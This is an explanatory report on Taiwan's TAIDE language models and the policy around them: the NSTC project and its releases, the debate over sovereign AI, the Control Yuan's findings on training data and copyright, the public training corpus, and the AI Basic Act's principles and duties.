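# TAIDE and Taiwan's AI governance: the AI Basic Act, AI Action Plan 2.0 and the AI Evaluation Center

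## What TAIDE is and which government bodies are involved

TAIDE, short for Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, is a family of language models for Taiwan and the government project that produces them. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions, translate and summarise. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level body responsible for research policy, launched the project in April 2023. The project's researchers take a model that a foreign company has trained and published, first Meta's Llama and later Google's Gemma, and train it further on text from Taiwan. The public can download most of the resulting models, and companies, universities and government agencies can build their own services on them.

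Three other parts of Taiwan's AI policy took shape in the same years. The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, has a programme called AI Action Plan 2.0 that runs from 2023 to 2026. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) set up an AI Evaluation Center (AIEC) to test AI products and models. In December 2025 the legislature passed a framework law, the AI Basic Act. TAIDE and these three parts have separate origins, and different bodies run them.

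### Why the government started it

The NSTC first announced TAIDE in February 2023, according to the Taipei Times. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the NSTC's *Industry, government and academia gathered to witness the release* (2023) presents TAIDE as a response to the rapid rise of ChatGPT and similar systems.

The council was worried about language and point of view. Taiwan writes Chinese in traditional characters and mainland China in simplified ones, and the two also differ in vocabulary and idiom. The Control Yuan's *調查報告*, an investigation report by Taiwan's constitutional watchdog, includes a December 2024 NSTC estimate that simplified Chinese made up no more than 2% of the training data behind OpenAI's models, and traditional Chinese less than 0.1%. OpenAI does not publish the make-up of its training data, so this is an outsider's guess. In Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE*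 (2026), Chang Chau-lyan, who heads the National Center for High-performance Computing, says that 90% of the Chinese-language text in mainstream international models comes from China. Chang argues that such models answer questions about Taiwan from a Chinese perspective. When the council released a new version in April 2024, it similarly told the Taipei Times (2024) that the programme aimed to tackle the bias of large international models.

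Early publicity raised expectations that the project later had to lower. In March 2023 the Taipei Times (2023) described the council's plan as a "Taiwanese ChatGPT" for public use. Chang now says that replacing ChatGPT "was never the idea", and the record from June 2023 mostly supports this. That month Wu Tsung-tsong, then the minister in charge of the NSTC, spoke of a model that agencies and firms would adapt for their own internal systems. AI Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted* reports that by May 2024 Wu was likening TAIDE to a car engine.

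### How the team makes a model

The TAIDE team starts with a base model that Meta or Google has already trained on a very large body of text. This initial training is the expensive part. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine which word the model produces next. A model with "7B" in its name has seven billion parameters.

The team then continues training the model on Taiwanese text. The model predicts what comes next in each passage, and its parameters are adjusted to reduce errors, which shifts its vocabulary and factual knowledge towards Taiwan. Much of its knowledge still comes from the foreign base model. The team then tunes it on the kinds of requests users will make, so that it follows instructions and can hold a conversation over several turns, and trains it to withhold inappropriate replies.

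TAIDE's training text is licensed. The team first asked Taiwan's intellectual property office whether it could use copyrighted material, and the office urged caution and a balance between the interests of rights holders and the AI industry. The NSTC told the Control Yuan that the team therefore asked the owners one by one for permission. Taiwan Panorama, one of the licensors, says the others include the Central News Agency, the Public Television Service, central government agencies and several online dictionaries.

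TAIDE's tuning focuses on five office tasks: writing articles, writing letters and emails, summarising, translating from English to Chinese, and translating from Chinese to English. Commercial assistants handle a wider range of tasks. The NSTC told the Control Yuan that it did not intend TAIDE to replace commercial models or compete with them for the market.

### The releases

The project's own *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* dates each version, but it wrongly lists Llama 2 as the base of the model that the NSTC showed in June 2023. Meta did not release Llama 2 until the following month, and the NSTC's announcement at the time names the original LLaMA.

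| Date | Model | Base model | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | TAIDE 7B | LLaMA (Meta) | First demonstration, without a public release |
| 15 April 2024 | TAIDE-LX-7B | Llama 2 (Meta) | First public release, open to commercial use |
| Spring 2024 | TAIDE-LX-13B | Llama 2 (Meta) | Larger version for research only |
| 29 April 2024 | Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1 | Llama 3 (Meta) | Preview on a newer base |
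| 11 February 2025 | Llama3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Takes in about 131,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, up from 8,000 |
| 22 August 2025 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat | Gemma 3 12B (Google) | Better at office tasks and longer conversations |
| 13 February 2026 | Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat-2602 | Gemma 3 12B (Google) | More knowledge of Taiwan, and less stilted Chinese |

In June 2023 the council promised a version for commercial use by the end of that year, but the first public release came later. More than 6,000 people downloaded it in under half a month, according to the NCHC's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024).

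Meta published Llama 3 on 19 April 2024. Taiwanese users asked for a traditional Chinese version, and the TAIDE team finished one in four days. Such speed is the main attraction of building on another company's model, but the timing and size of each new TAIDE model then depend largely on what Meta or Google publishes.

For the February 2026 update, the team kept the same base and added what it calls mid-training, a further round of training on selected high-quality Taiwanese text. One aim was to remove "translationese", Chinese that reads as if translated from another language. In June 2026, this was still the newest entry on TAIDE's page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The council has meanwhile turned to a new model that would handle more than text. Chuang's *NSTC forms task force to lead Taiwan's multimodal AI foundation model development* reports that the council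 set up a group for this in April 2026.

### Who does what

The NSTC owns the project. It recruited professors from several universities and from Academia Sinica, the national research academy, to direct the core work, with the applied mathematician Lee Yuh-jye as chief convener. Two institutes of the National Applied Research Laboratories, which belong to the NSTC, do much of the remaining work. The National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC) runs the supercomputers, optimizes training on them and offers a cloud platform for applications. The Science and Technology Policy Research and Information Center collects and screens the training text.

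The NSTC, which builds TAIDE, also has a role in regulation. It wrote the first draft of the AI Basic Act, which sets principles for AI models, and opened it for public comment from July to September 2024. According to TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025), MODA then took over the drafting. The Executive Yuan approved the bill on 28 August 2025. The final Act still makes the NSTC the competent authority, responsible for administering the law.

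The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) opened in August 2022 and is younger than the other bodies. Its founding statute puts it in charge of planning and coordinating how government agencies manage data, and of getting them to publish more of it. Its second task is AI governance, under which it lists standards for evaluating AI and a risk framework to help each sector's regulators. This work also includes the AI Evaluation Center (AIEC), which dates from December 2023, according to the Taipei Times' *Government outlines AI program plans*.

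The digital ministry, MODA, had a role in TAIDE from the beginning. When the NSTC presented TAIDE's first results in June 2023, it assigned MODA to evaluate the project's models "to build its trustworthiness". The "trustworthy" in TAIDE's name was therefore meant to depend partly on MODA's tests, though MODA had no centre to run them until half a year later. MODA also promotes the model. It told the Control Yuan that in 2024 it gave 60 software firms and start-ups access to computing power, and that 22 of them chose to adapt TAIDE.

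The Executive Yuan oversees both. It approves programmes, sends bills to the legislature, and is supposed to decide who does what when ministries' responsibilities overlap. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a national AI strategy committee under the Basic Act.

### Two pillars

Audrey Tang, MODA's first minister, described this division of labour while discussing draft guidelines for officials who use generative AI. Tang said that Taiwan's strategy had two pillars: the science ministry (the NSTC) makes its own foundation model, TAIDE, and the digital ministry works on "assurance and democratizing", which for Tang covered aligning models with what people want and forecasting the effects of generative models.

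Assurance here means giving people grounds to trust a system through tests, standards and public scrutiny. The activities of the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) broadly fit this description. Besides the evaluation centre and its guidelines, the ministry has held deliberative events for citizens and become a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project, an international non-governmental organisation.

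Tang's account of the first pillar is looser. A foundation model is usually one that its maker has trained from scratch on broad data, whereas TAIDE's makers start from Meta's or Google's models. The pillars are also less separate than the image suggests, because MODA was to evaluate what the NSTC built. The formula is most useful as a statement of who leads on what. It does not show whether having the model makes the assurance easier.

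### Action Plan 2.0 and TAIDE's formal basis

Action Plan 2.0 covers 2023 to 2026 and follows the first Taiwan AI Action Plan, which ran from 2018 to 2021 with NT$40 billion in funding. The government credits the first plan with training some 33,000 people for AI-related work. The new plan's main target is to raise the value of Taiwan's AI industry above NT$250 billion (about US$8 billion), according to AI Taiwan's *Executive Yuan announces artificial intelligence plan* (June 2023). In the same announcement, the government promised a draft AI basic act by September 2023, but the NSTC's draft came ten months after that deadline.

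The plan has five themes, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *晶片驅動臺灣產業創新* (2025), a programme for spreading AI through industry, sets out as follows:

- improving and enlarging the pool of talent
- deepening technology and developing industry
- improving the operating environment
- raising Taiwan's international influence
- responding to humanistic and social issues

The evaluation centre (AIEC) comes under the plan's third theme. One of that theme's priority items is to establish a centre for evaluating AI products and systems, and to promote AI norms and standards that connect with international ones. The Administration for Digital Industries, an agency of MODA, quotes this item as background in its draft guide to AI testing, *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024).

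The Control Yuan traces TAIDE to the Smart Nation programme, which the Executive Yuan began in 2016 as a plan for the digital economy and later upgraded and renamed. Under that programme, the NSTC started a "TAIDE preliminary project" in April 2023 and carried it out through a science and technology fund that serves several ministries. The Control Yuan lists Action Plan 2.0 as a separate cabinet AI policy.

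The official summaries of the plan, in the June 2023 announcement and two MODA documents, do not include TAIDE among its items. A footnote in MODA's industry programme lists TAIDE as a possible base for the programme's own industry-specific models, along with Breeze, another traditional Chinese model, and open international models. The plan's full text may still mention TAIDE. The record does show that TAIDE's authority and first funding came through the Smart Nation programme. The evaluation centre's place in policy comes from the Action Plan, and the link between the two is the task that the NSTC gave MODA in June 2023.

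### Timeline

It is unclear when the Executive Yuan approved Action Plan 2.0. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) industry programme gives the date as February 2023 in two places and April 2024 in a third, and the later date may refer to a revision. The source for the passage of the AI Basic Act is MODA's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, whose title uses a different English name for the law.

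| Date | Strand | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Plan, model | The Executive Yuan approves Action Plan 2.0; the NSTC announces TAIDE |
| 27 April 2023 | Model | The NSTC formally launches TAIDE |
| June 2023 | Plan, model | The cabinet presents the plan; the NSTC shows a first 7B model |
| December 2023 | Evaluation centre | MODA sets up the AIEC |
| 15 April 2024 | Model | The first public TAIDE model appears |
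| 15 July 2024 | Law | The NSTC opens its draft AI Basic Act for comment |
| 22 August 2025 | Model | TAIDE moves from Meta's base models to Google's |
| 28 August 2025 | Law | The Executive Yuan approves the bill |
| 23 December 2025 | Law | The legislature passes the AI Basic Act |
| 14 January 2026 | Law | The Act takes effect |
| 13 February 2026 | Model | The team releases Gemma-3-TAIDE-12b-Chat-2602 |
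| End of 2026 | Plan | Action Plan 2.0 runs out |

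## What makes the model sovereign, and what the state supplied

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, adapt and run under its own control, with its own data. TAIDE did not start out with that label. Lee Yuh-jye, who initiated the project, told Domino Theory that he first heard the term when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, used it at a summit in February 2024. Lee had been working on TAIDE for a year by then.

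People in Taiwan disagree about how much control sovereign AI requires. The copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin (2025) gives a strict definition in *「主權AI」合法利用著作之精進可能*, under which a country must not depend on foreigners for the key technology, training, algorithms, operation or data. TAIDE plainly fails it. The digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, asks for less. According to the Taiwanese commentator iamhlb (2026) in *當 Fable 一夜被關掉*, Lin wants important models to run inside Taiwan under Taiwanese law, to know the country's language, society and history, and to understand freedom, democracy and the rule of law. A well-tuned American model installed in Taipei could meet that standard.

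Dai Hao-jun, an associate professor at Shih Hsin University, offers a definition between these two. According to Newtalk's *AI 主權非「全都自己來」* (2026), Dai told a forum in August 2026 that no country needs to build everything itself, from chips to models. Under what Dai calls "controlled interdependence," a country may rely on foreign suppliers as long as it keeps control of the critical points, has alternatives, and makes its own decisions. The law professor Yang Yueh-ping added at the same forum that complete self-sufficiency is also risky, because a disaster at home could take down everything at once.

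Dai's definition is the most useful of these for judging TAIDE, because applying it means asking what Taiwan could still do if a foreign supplier withdrew. The answer differs for data, the base model, computing power and deployment.

### What Taiwan controls in TAIDE

Taiwan controls the data that the TAIDE team added, because the team chose the text and holds licences for it. iamhlb puts the amount at 22 billion tokens of traditional Chinese for the February 2026 version. Meta and Google chose the much larger body of text used to train the base models, and the team cannot inspect or change it.

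The TAIDE team does not control the base model, but it has some protection against losing access to one. Meta and Google publish the weights of Llama and Gemma, so neither company can switch off a copy already downloaded. The team's move from Llama to Gemma in 2025 also showed that it can change suppliers. However, it cannot repeat the original training, and the strongest open-weight models now come from China, which narrows the choice for a project that exists to counter Chinese influence.

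Taiwan's computing power is only partly sovereign. The NCHC brought the Nano 5 supercomputer online in 2025 and, according to Taiwan Panorama, planned to add Nano 4 in the first half of 2026. According to the Control Yuan, Taiwan had 103.5 petaflops of supercomputing capacity in November 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). That ranked eleventh in the world and was about a ninth of Japan's capacity. The government aims to build 480 petaflops by 2029. Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips, but Nvidia designs and sells the processors in these machines, and Lee told Domino Theory that the government cannot afford many of them.

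Control is strongest over where the model runs and who runs it. A company or agency can install TAIDE on its own server and send no data abroad. This also protects users if a foreign supplier cuts off access. According to iamhlb, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting foreigners use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without an export licence. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. Local copies of TAIDE would have kept working, but they could not have replaced Fable, because TAIDE is a small model tuned for office tasks.

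### The argument for a national model

TAIDE's supporters rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Foreign models have learned from very little Taiwanese text.
2. As a result, their answers displace Taiwanese usage and values.
3. A model with state backing can correct this.
4. Enough people will use that model for the correction to matter.

The evidence for scarcity is thin but consistent. The NSTC's guess was under 0.1% for OpenAI's models, and Lee gave a lower figure at a Control Yuan hearing. He said that Chinese of all kinds makes up about 2% of such data and that Taiwan accounts for about 1% of that, or 0.02% of the total. A small share can still be a large amount, since 0.1% of ten trillion tokens is ten billion, nearly half of what the TAIDE team used. The better complaint is that the model learns Chinese from far more mainland text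 than Taiwanese text.

Supporters disagree about whether Chinese or American influence is displacing Taiwanese culture. Lee started TAIDE after noticing that ChatGPT gave very "Chinese" answers to questions in Mandarin. Chien Lee-feng, an industry adviser to the cabinet, told government meetings in 2023 and 2024 that English content shapes ChatGPT's Chinese answers, so that users become Americanised without noticing. Tsai Tzong-han, who convened TAIDE's model group, expressed a similar concern in Taiwan FactCheck Center's *台版ChatGPT「TAIDE」為何重要*. Tsai had watched students put their teachers' questions straight to GPT, and feared that much local culture would vanish if everyone relied on one American company's product. If American influence is the problem, building on Llama or Gemma is an odd remedy, since both are American models.

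The main technical doubt is whether further training can correct a foreign base model at all. Hou Yi-hsiu, then secretary-general of the Taiwan AI Academy Foundation and now a deputy digital minister, told the Control Yuan that it was like teaching a foreign student, who keeps the accent however long the lessons last. The research that iamhlb collects is more encouraging, though mixed. In a 2026 study of Singapore, fine-tuning made a model 17.4 percentage points more accurate on average at predicting the values of groups it had not seen, but the gap widened for some groups. In an experiment, Audrey Tang, the former digital minister, got a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to treat Taiwan's status as a disputed question, as it already did with Crimea, but the official line it had memorised stayed in its weights.

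A further difficulty is that a national team can make real gains and still fall behind the next general-purpose release. Singapore's SEA-LION project also adapts foreign models with public money. In July 2026 its newest version scored 72.69 on a test of South-East Asian languages and culture, up from 67.25 for its base model, but Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 75.16 with no regional training. The team keeps its text, methods and staff, and can apply them to a newer base model.

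Others object to the state's role. Alice Yang, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Domino Theory that governments care more about controlling people than about free thought, and that a state project could squeeze out small companies. Ko Ju-chun, an opposition legislator who supports sovereign AI, wanted civic groups such as g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to audit TAIDE for misuse. Control is less of a concern with TAIDE than it would be with a compulsory or closed system, because anyone can download the model, alter it or ignore it. But the team decides which texts represent Taiwan, and outside auditors could usefully examine that choice.

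Tang has a related objection to the idea of one national model, arguing that some countries use such a model to marginalise vulnerable groups. Tang prefers to speak of "civic AI", in which sovereignty belongs to language communities, including Taiwan's 16 Indigenous nations. Tang describes a repeatable process in which each community owns the data about itself and draws its own boundaries for AI. TAIDE's licensing of text from agencies and publishers respects owners' rights, but it falls far short of the community control Tang describes.

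The premise about use is the weakest. Chang points out that the government can tell its own agencies and schools to use TAIDE, but the market will decide the rest. Chang suggests that if Taiwanese people are used to international systems, an open "sovereign corpus" that foreign developers can train on might achieve more than a national model. Lee made a more modest claim when speaking about ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, saying that with TAIDE "at least people have a choice" (quoted in Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools*, 2024). TAIDE can provide that choice even if few people use it, but it would then do little to preserve a culture.

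Two of Tsai's arguments avoid this problem because they would hold even if the public never used TAIDE. The first is that civil servants are not allowed to send confidential data to GPT, so they need a model they can run themselves. The second is that a country that uses only foreign models loses the ability to do its own research.

### The Academia Sinica model of October 2023

A different model, CKIP-Llama-2-7b, did most to turn these worries into public policy. Researchers at Academia Sinica released a test version of the model, a Traditional Chinese adaptation of Meta's Llama 2, in October 2023. When users asked who "our country's leader" was, it answered Xi Jinping. It also gave the national day as 1 October, China's national day, instead of 10 October, Taiwan's. The academy soon took the model offline.

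Its explanation, as Global Voices reports it, was that a small team with little money had tuned the model on inadequate and biased data. The researchers had converted simplified Chinese datasets into traditional characters, which changed the script but not the content, so "our country" in the training examples still meant China.

The incident is better evidence that the text developers add matters than that Taiwan needed a model of its own. Many people drew the second conclusion, but the model was already Taiwanese and came from a public institution. TAIDE's first public release used the same base, Llama 2, and added text from Taiwanese government bodies, newspapers and universities. The academy's researchers had used mainland data because it was free and easy to get, while no Taiwanese equivalent was available to download.

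### What the Control Yuan found

Because of the incident, the Control Yuan investigated whether the government had done enough to supply text, computing power and testing for language models. In its April 2025 report, it used TAIDE as its main example and found both the Executive Yuan and the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) at fault over data.

TAIDE's team had obtained 58 datasets from the public sector, 13 of them from official periodicals. The investigators looked for all 58 on the government's open data platform and found only two in full, a finance ministry glossary and a list of tourist sights in Tainan. The platform had either nothing for the others or only links, titles or incomplete text. Most of the platform's more than 50,000 datasets were statistics and lists, which serve its original aims of transparency and convenience but do little to teach a model how to write.

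The same mismatch probably explains why the team used none of the roughly 1,692 datasets that MODA offered after a meeting in August 2023. The investigators blamed MODA for not knowing what had become of its data, and the NSTC for not telling MODA what was wrong. MODA replied that its platform was meant to list what agencies publish and did not collect data on request. The TAIDE team continued to approach agencies one at a time.

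Government websites were another possible source. MODA checked 186 of them and found that four had waived all rights in their content. Three belonged to MODA and its agencies, and the fourth to Yunlin County. Agencies could also choose among three standard licences that allow reuse with attribution, so the count of four understates how open the sites were. But the notices did not specify which items on a page they covered, so the team still had to ask.

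### Why the team asked for permission source by source

Taiwan's copyright law explains much of this slow work. Training a model involves copying text, and in June 2023 the intellectual property office advised that developers need the owner's consent to copy protected works for training, unless the use is fair. Fair use depends on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Only a court can decide whether a particular use qualifies, and no Taiwanese court had yet ruled on AI training. The team could not know whether training without consent would be legal, so it asked each owner for a licence that also let it pass rights on to others.

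Chang notes that laws, official documents and court judgments have no copyright in Taiwan, so they need no licence. Most other material needs permission even after it is published. Researchers keep the copyright in reports that the NSTC puts on its website. One agency had bought only the right to display and publicise what a contractor wrote for its site, so it could not have licensed the text to TAIDE. Public bodies were also sometimes less willing than private ones to give text away. The Central News Agency, which the Control Yuan counts as part of the public sector, asked the team for a fee, while the commercial news site ETtoday offered its articles for free.

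The delays affected the model itself. Lee told Domino Theory that the team kept TAIDE to seven or eight billion parameters because it lacked enough lawful text for anything larger. Japan's copyright law is more permissive, and its culture agency has taken the initial view that an exception for data mining can cover AI training. Most of the lawyers the Control Yuan consulted wanted Taiwan to legislate too. Chang proposed letting developers use works without consent if they paid the owners. The office preferred to wait and see how foreign courts ruled. The investigators accepted that copyright needs international coordination, but thought that a government that wanted to lead in AI could not keep waiting.

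### Staffing and use

The TAIDE team shrank even as ministers described AI as a strategic technology. It went from six full-time engineers in its first phase to two in its second, and from 32 part-time staff to 22. Hou said in February 2025 that AI development was a long war, and that the state could not fund it one year and drop it the next. The Control Yuan agreed and asked the cabinet to reconsider whether TAIDE should remain a temporary project.

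In 2024, 22 of the 60 firms in MODA's computing scheme fine-tuned TAIDE, which is the best early measure of demand for the model. That is a respectable share, since the firms could have chosen other open models. However, it does not measure how many people use the resulting services, and it covers only firms that already wanted to train a model. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) reports that it had helped 186 firms train 266 models by December 2025, but does not say how many of those were based on TAIDE.

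Organisations without such skills tend to buy a finished product. The Control Yuan listed well over a dozen that had adopted a leading commercial AI service, including the education ministry, TSMC and several hospitals. Customers need no hardware of their own to use such a service, which works with existing office software and comes with assurances about copyright. They seldom switch once they are used to it, so the investigators feared that TAIDE would be marginalised.

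The NSTC replied that TAIDE was not competing with such services, and that they might affect it but did not threaten it, because its knowledge of Taiwan was better. This is a fair defence of a tool for agencies and developers. But if TAIDE does not compete with those services, most people will keep getting their answers from the foreign models that the council considers biased, which undermines much of the cultural argument.

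In *Taiwan's experience getting a local-language AI past the classroom door*, Thian describes a pilot in a Tainan primary school that uses a chatbot to teach Taiwanese and English. A university team built the chatbot on TAIDE after Meta's translation model had handled local expressions poorly. At first, logging in took too long, and some teachers expected extra work or feared that their inexperience would disrupt lessons. The team introduced scratch cards with login codes, simplified the screens and visited the school to help. TAIDE handles the translation, while an adapted OpenAI model recognises the children's speech. The service relies on the NCHC's servers, and the team is now working on a version that runs offline on the school's own machines.

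### What has changed since the report

The government has acted most clearly on training text. On 24 December 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) opened the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus, a central collection that developers can apply to use, with text from more than 200 agencies. MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online* also announced standard licence terms, drawn up with the intellectual property office to spare developers separate negotiations. These measures address the problem that had slowed TAIDE down, but only for text whose owners agree to contribute.

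The corpus then grew quickly. The July figure below comes from iamhlb, the August one from SETN's *資服等業者申請使用主權AI訓練語料庫* (2026), and the latest from 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026).

| Date | Tokens | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 0.6 billion | More than 2,000 |
| July 2026 | 1.46 billion | No figure |
| August 2026 | More than 2 billion | About 5,000 |
| December 2026 | 6.5 billion | More than 8,000 |

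The environment ministry supplied about 3.5 billion tokens, more than half of the final total, largely from research on water quality, climate and environmental protection. This technical prose is useful, but it will not teach a model much about how people in Taiwan talk or see their history. Other contributions suit that purpose better, such as transcripts from the public Taiwanese-language television channel and literary yearbooks from the culture ministry. The whole corpus is less than a third of the 22 billion tokens used to train the latest TAIDE.

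TAIDE and Google have both applied to use the corpus, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Government Supports AI Through Open Data*. By the end of August, 59 people or organisations had applied. If Google trains on the text, Taiwanese usage could reach far more people through its models than through TAIDE, much as Chang proposed. When the ministry held an event in December 2026 to show what developers had done with the corpus, the three speakers came from the open-source group Twinkle AI and two companies, and none came from TAIDE.

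The NCHC has tried to make TAIDE easier to adopt. In June 2026 it opened a support scheme that offers companies and other teams computing power, training workshops and use of its development platform, as the Central News Agency's *國研院國網中心推AI賦能方案與工作坊* (2026) reports. The scheme follows the Control Yuan's advice to lower the cost of getting started.

Chuang writes that the council had reversed earlier doubts about TAIDE by April 2026, when it set up its task force for a multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text. The programme for an NCHC event on 10 November, Digitimes' *從研發到產業* (2026), lists a talk on the results by Liao Hong-yuan, who directs Academia Sinica's Institute of Information Science. It calls the work a "new-generation multimodal sovereign AI model", without the TAIDE name, and introduces TAIDE separately. The two therefore look like separate models for now,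 and it is unclear whether the new one will be released as TAIDE.

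## What the AI Basic Act and the generative AI guidelines require

### What a basic act is

In Taiwan, a basic act is a statute with the same legal rank as any other. It sets the aims and principles of a policy field and assigns tasks to government bodies. The opening articles of the older Fundamental Science and Technology Act, for example, direct the government to fund research, keep that funding growing and support public laboratories. Lawyers contrast basic acts with "operative laws" (作用法), which set out what people and firms must or must not do and usually attach penalties. The Personal Data Protection Act is an operative law. According to the Taiwan Bar Association's *淺談當前人工智慧發展的若干重要法律議題* (2024), it already applies when someone builds or uses AI with personal data.

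The AI Basic Act has 20 articles and creates no fines, licences or inspections. Other laws apply where it has no rule (Article 1). *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, by the copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin (2026), describes the Act as turning ethical guidelines into policy principles with legal status. Government bodies must follow those principles and write the laws that put them into practice.

### From draft to law

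Chang traces the first bill for an AI basic law to May 2019, and the Taiwan People's Party proposed another in September 2022. The government's first draft, from the NSTC in July 2024, had 18 articles. MODA later took over the drafting.

The seven principles at the centre of the draft changed little. The NSTC official 王 (2025), in *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程*, lists sustainability, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, and safety among those in the cabinet's bill of August 2025, and all of them are in the Act. The larger changes concern who has to act:

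- **Leadership.** The NSTC's draft named no competent authority and no national committee. The Act provides for both.
- **Sector rules.** Under the draft, the ministries that regulate each industry "may" write risk rules for it. Under the Act they must, though only as far as managing the risks requires.
- **Type of framework.** The draft spoke of grading risks, and the Act speaks of classifying them. The European Union's AI Act ties duties to levels of risk. Taiwan's framework lists kinds of risk and leaves each ministry to judge how serious they are.

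The rule on data and culture moved from Article 15 of the draft to Article 13 of the Act. Both versions require the government to improve the quality and quantity of Taiwan's AI data. The draft's stated goal was for the results of training to "sustain" (維繫) the country's multicultural values, while Article 13 requires results that are sufficient to "show" (展現) them. The new standard is lower and easier to test. A tester can check whether a model's answers show knowledge of Hakka customs or Indigenous history, whereas whether the model helps sustain a culture depends on how many people use it and what they do with it. The article also requires the government to protect intellectual property, which supports the TAIDE team's slow practice of asking for licences.

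### The seven principles and the government's duties

Article 4 sets the principles that the government must follow when it promotes AI research and use. The English names below come from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' summary page on the law, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*.

- **Sustainable development and well-being:** consider fairness and the environment, and train people for the changes that AI brings.
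- **Human autonomy:** respect basic rights and cultural values, and allow human oversight.
- **Privacy protection and data governance:** use no more personal data than necessary, and open up data that is not sensitive.
- **Cyber security and safety:** protect systems against attack and keep them robust.
- **Transparency and explainability:** disclose or label AI output appropriately, so that people can judge its risks.
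- **Fairness and non-discrimination:** avoid bias as far as possible.
- **Accountability:** make sure that someone takes responsibility, both inside the organisation and towards society.

Other articles turn parts of this list into tasks. The table lists the ones that matter most for a publicly funded model. A "sector regulator" is the ministry or commission in charge of a field such as health or finance.

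| Article | Who must act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | MODA and other agencies | Provide or recommend evaluation tools that help sector regulators deal with high-risk products |
| 10 | The government | Publish a yearly report on the results of its AI spending and support |
| 13 | The government | Set up ways to open, share and reuse data, and improve the data used for AI |
| 16 | MODA, then sector regulators | Promote a risk classification framework, then write risk-based rules that follow it |
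| 17 | The government | Settle liability for high-risk uses, and provide remedies, compensation or insurance |
| 19 | The government | Assess the risks of its own AI use, and write usage rules or internal controls |

The Act mentions neither TAIDE nor sovereign AI. The closest provision, Article 13, concerns data, and the government could fulfill its duty under that article through its public corpus, without owning a model.

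The Act nevertheless affects TAIDE more than it affects a private model. The NSTC must follow Article 4 when it develops TAIDE, while a company has to do so only if another law requires the same thing. Article 17 exempts research from its liability rules until the results are tested in real conditions or used to build a service. A service for citizens that runs on TAIDE would therefore fall under those rules if a regulator classed it as high-risk.

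### Whether the Act binds private firms

In the law firm White & Case's *AI Watch* tracker, the lawyers Li and Hsiung conclude that the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector. The text largely supports them, since nearly every duty falls on "the government" or a named ministry. Even the principle that AI output should carry appropriate disclosure is on a list that the government follows when it promotes AI.

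A sentence in Article 5 fits their reading least well. When a sector regulator, after consulting MODA, finds that an AI product or system is a high-risk application, the product must carry clear notices or warnings. In practice the maker or seller, which may well be a private firm, would have to add them. But this duty begins only after an official decision, and the Act sets no penalty for ignoring it. MODA's risk classification framework also treats the duty as one for regulators to impose on the firms they oversee.

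Li and Hsiung are therefore right about direct duties, but firms should still expect indirect ones. Article 16 requires regulators to restrict or ban harmful uses under the laws they administer. Article 18 gives the government two years, until January 2028, to fill gaps in its rules. Until then, where existing rules do not cover a case, regulators must interpret and apply them in line with the Act. Under Article 11, however, if AI rules conflict with other regulations, officials should give priority to new technology and services, provided they respect the seven principles.

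### The NSTC as developer and competent authority

The NSTC owns TAIDE, and Article 2 also makes it the Act's competent authority at the national level. It provides the staff for the national AI strategy committee and drafts the development blueprint that the committee reviews. Sector regulators must also consult it when they interpret the law to fill a gap.

This creates a conflict of interest, most obviously over money. NSTC staff write the blueprint that will guide spending on computing power, data and models, and the NSTC's own model, TAIDE, competes for those funds. The NSTC could present TAIDE as the natural way to meet the Act's cultural aims even if a shared corpus would meet them better. No article of the Act requires the NSTC to recuse itself from decisions about TAIDE or submit them to independent review.

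Regulatory favouritism is less of a danger, because the NSTC has little regulatory power under the Act. It cannot license a model, fine a company or order a product off the market. IAPP's *Taiwan's strategic leap into AI* notes that many operational tasks go to MODA. Sector regulators write the rules for their own fields, and the premier chairs the committee. The NSTC has also trained a language model, so it knows first-hand how hard it is to find lawful text or correct a biased answer.

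MODA is only a partial check because it also promotes TAIDE to software firms. The Control Yuan has shown that an outside body can examine the project, but it does so after the fact. The yearly report under Article 10 could help if it listed TAIDE's costs, users and test results alongside those of other open models. The Act requires "assessment opinions" in that report but does not specify who should write them.

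### How the government is carrying out the Act

In May 2026, Premier Cho Jung-tai gave agencies until July to assess the risks of their own AI use and a year to set up internal controls, Focus Taiwan reported. Ministries must produce the rules and industry guidelines for their fields by January 2028.

MODA issued its risk framework, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), on 7 July 2026, and it took effect at once. It lists 20 types of risk: eight technical flaws, six problems that arise in use, and six effects on society or the environment. A regulator works through four steps:

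1. List the ways in which its industry uses AI or plans to.
2. Check each use against the 20 types.
3. Decide whether the use could cause serious harm.
4. Compare the risk with existing rules, and fill the gaps.

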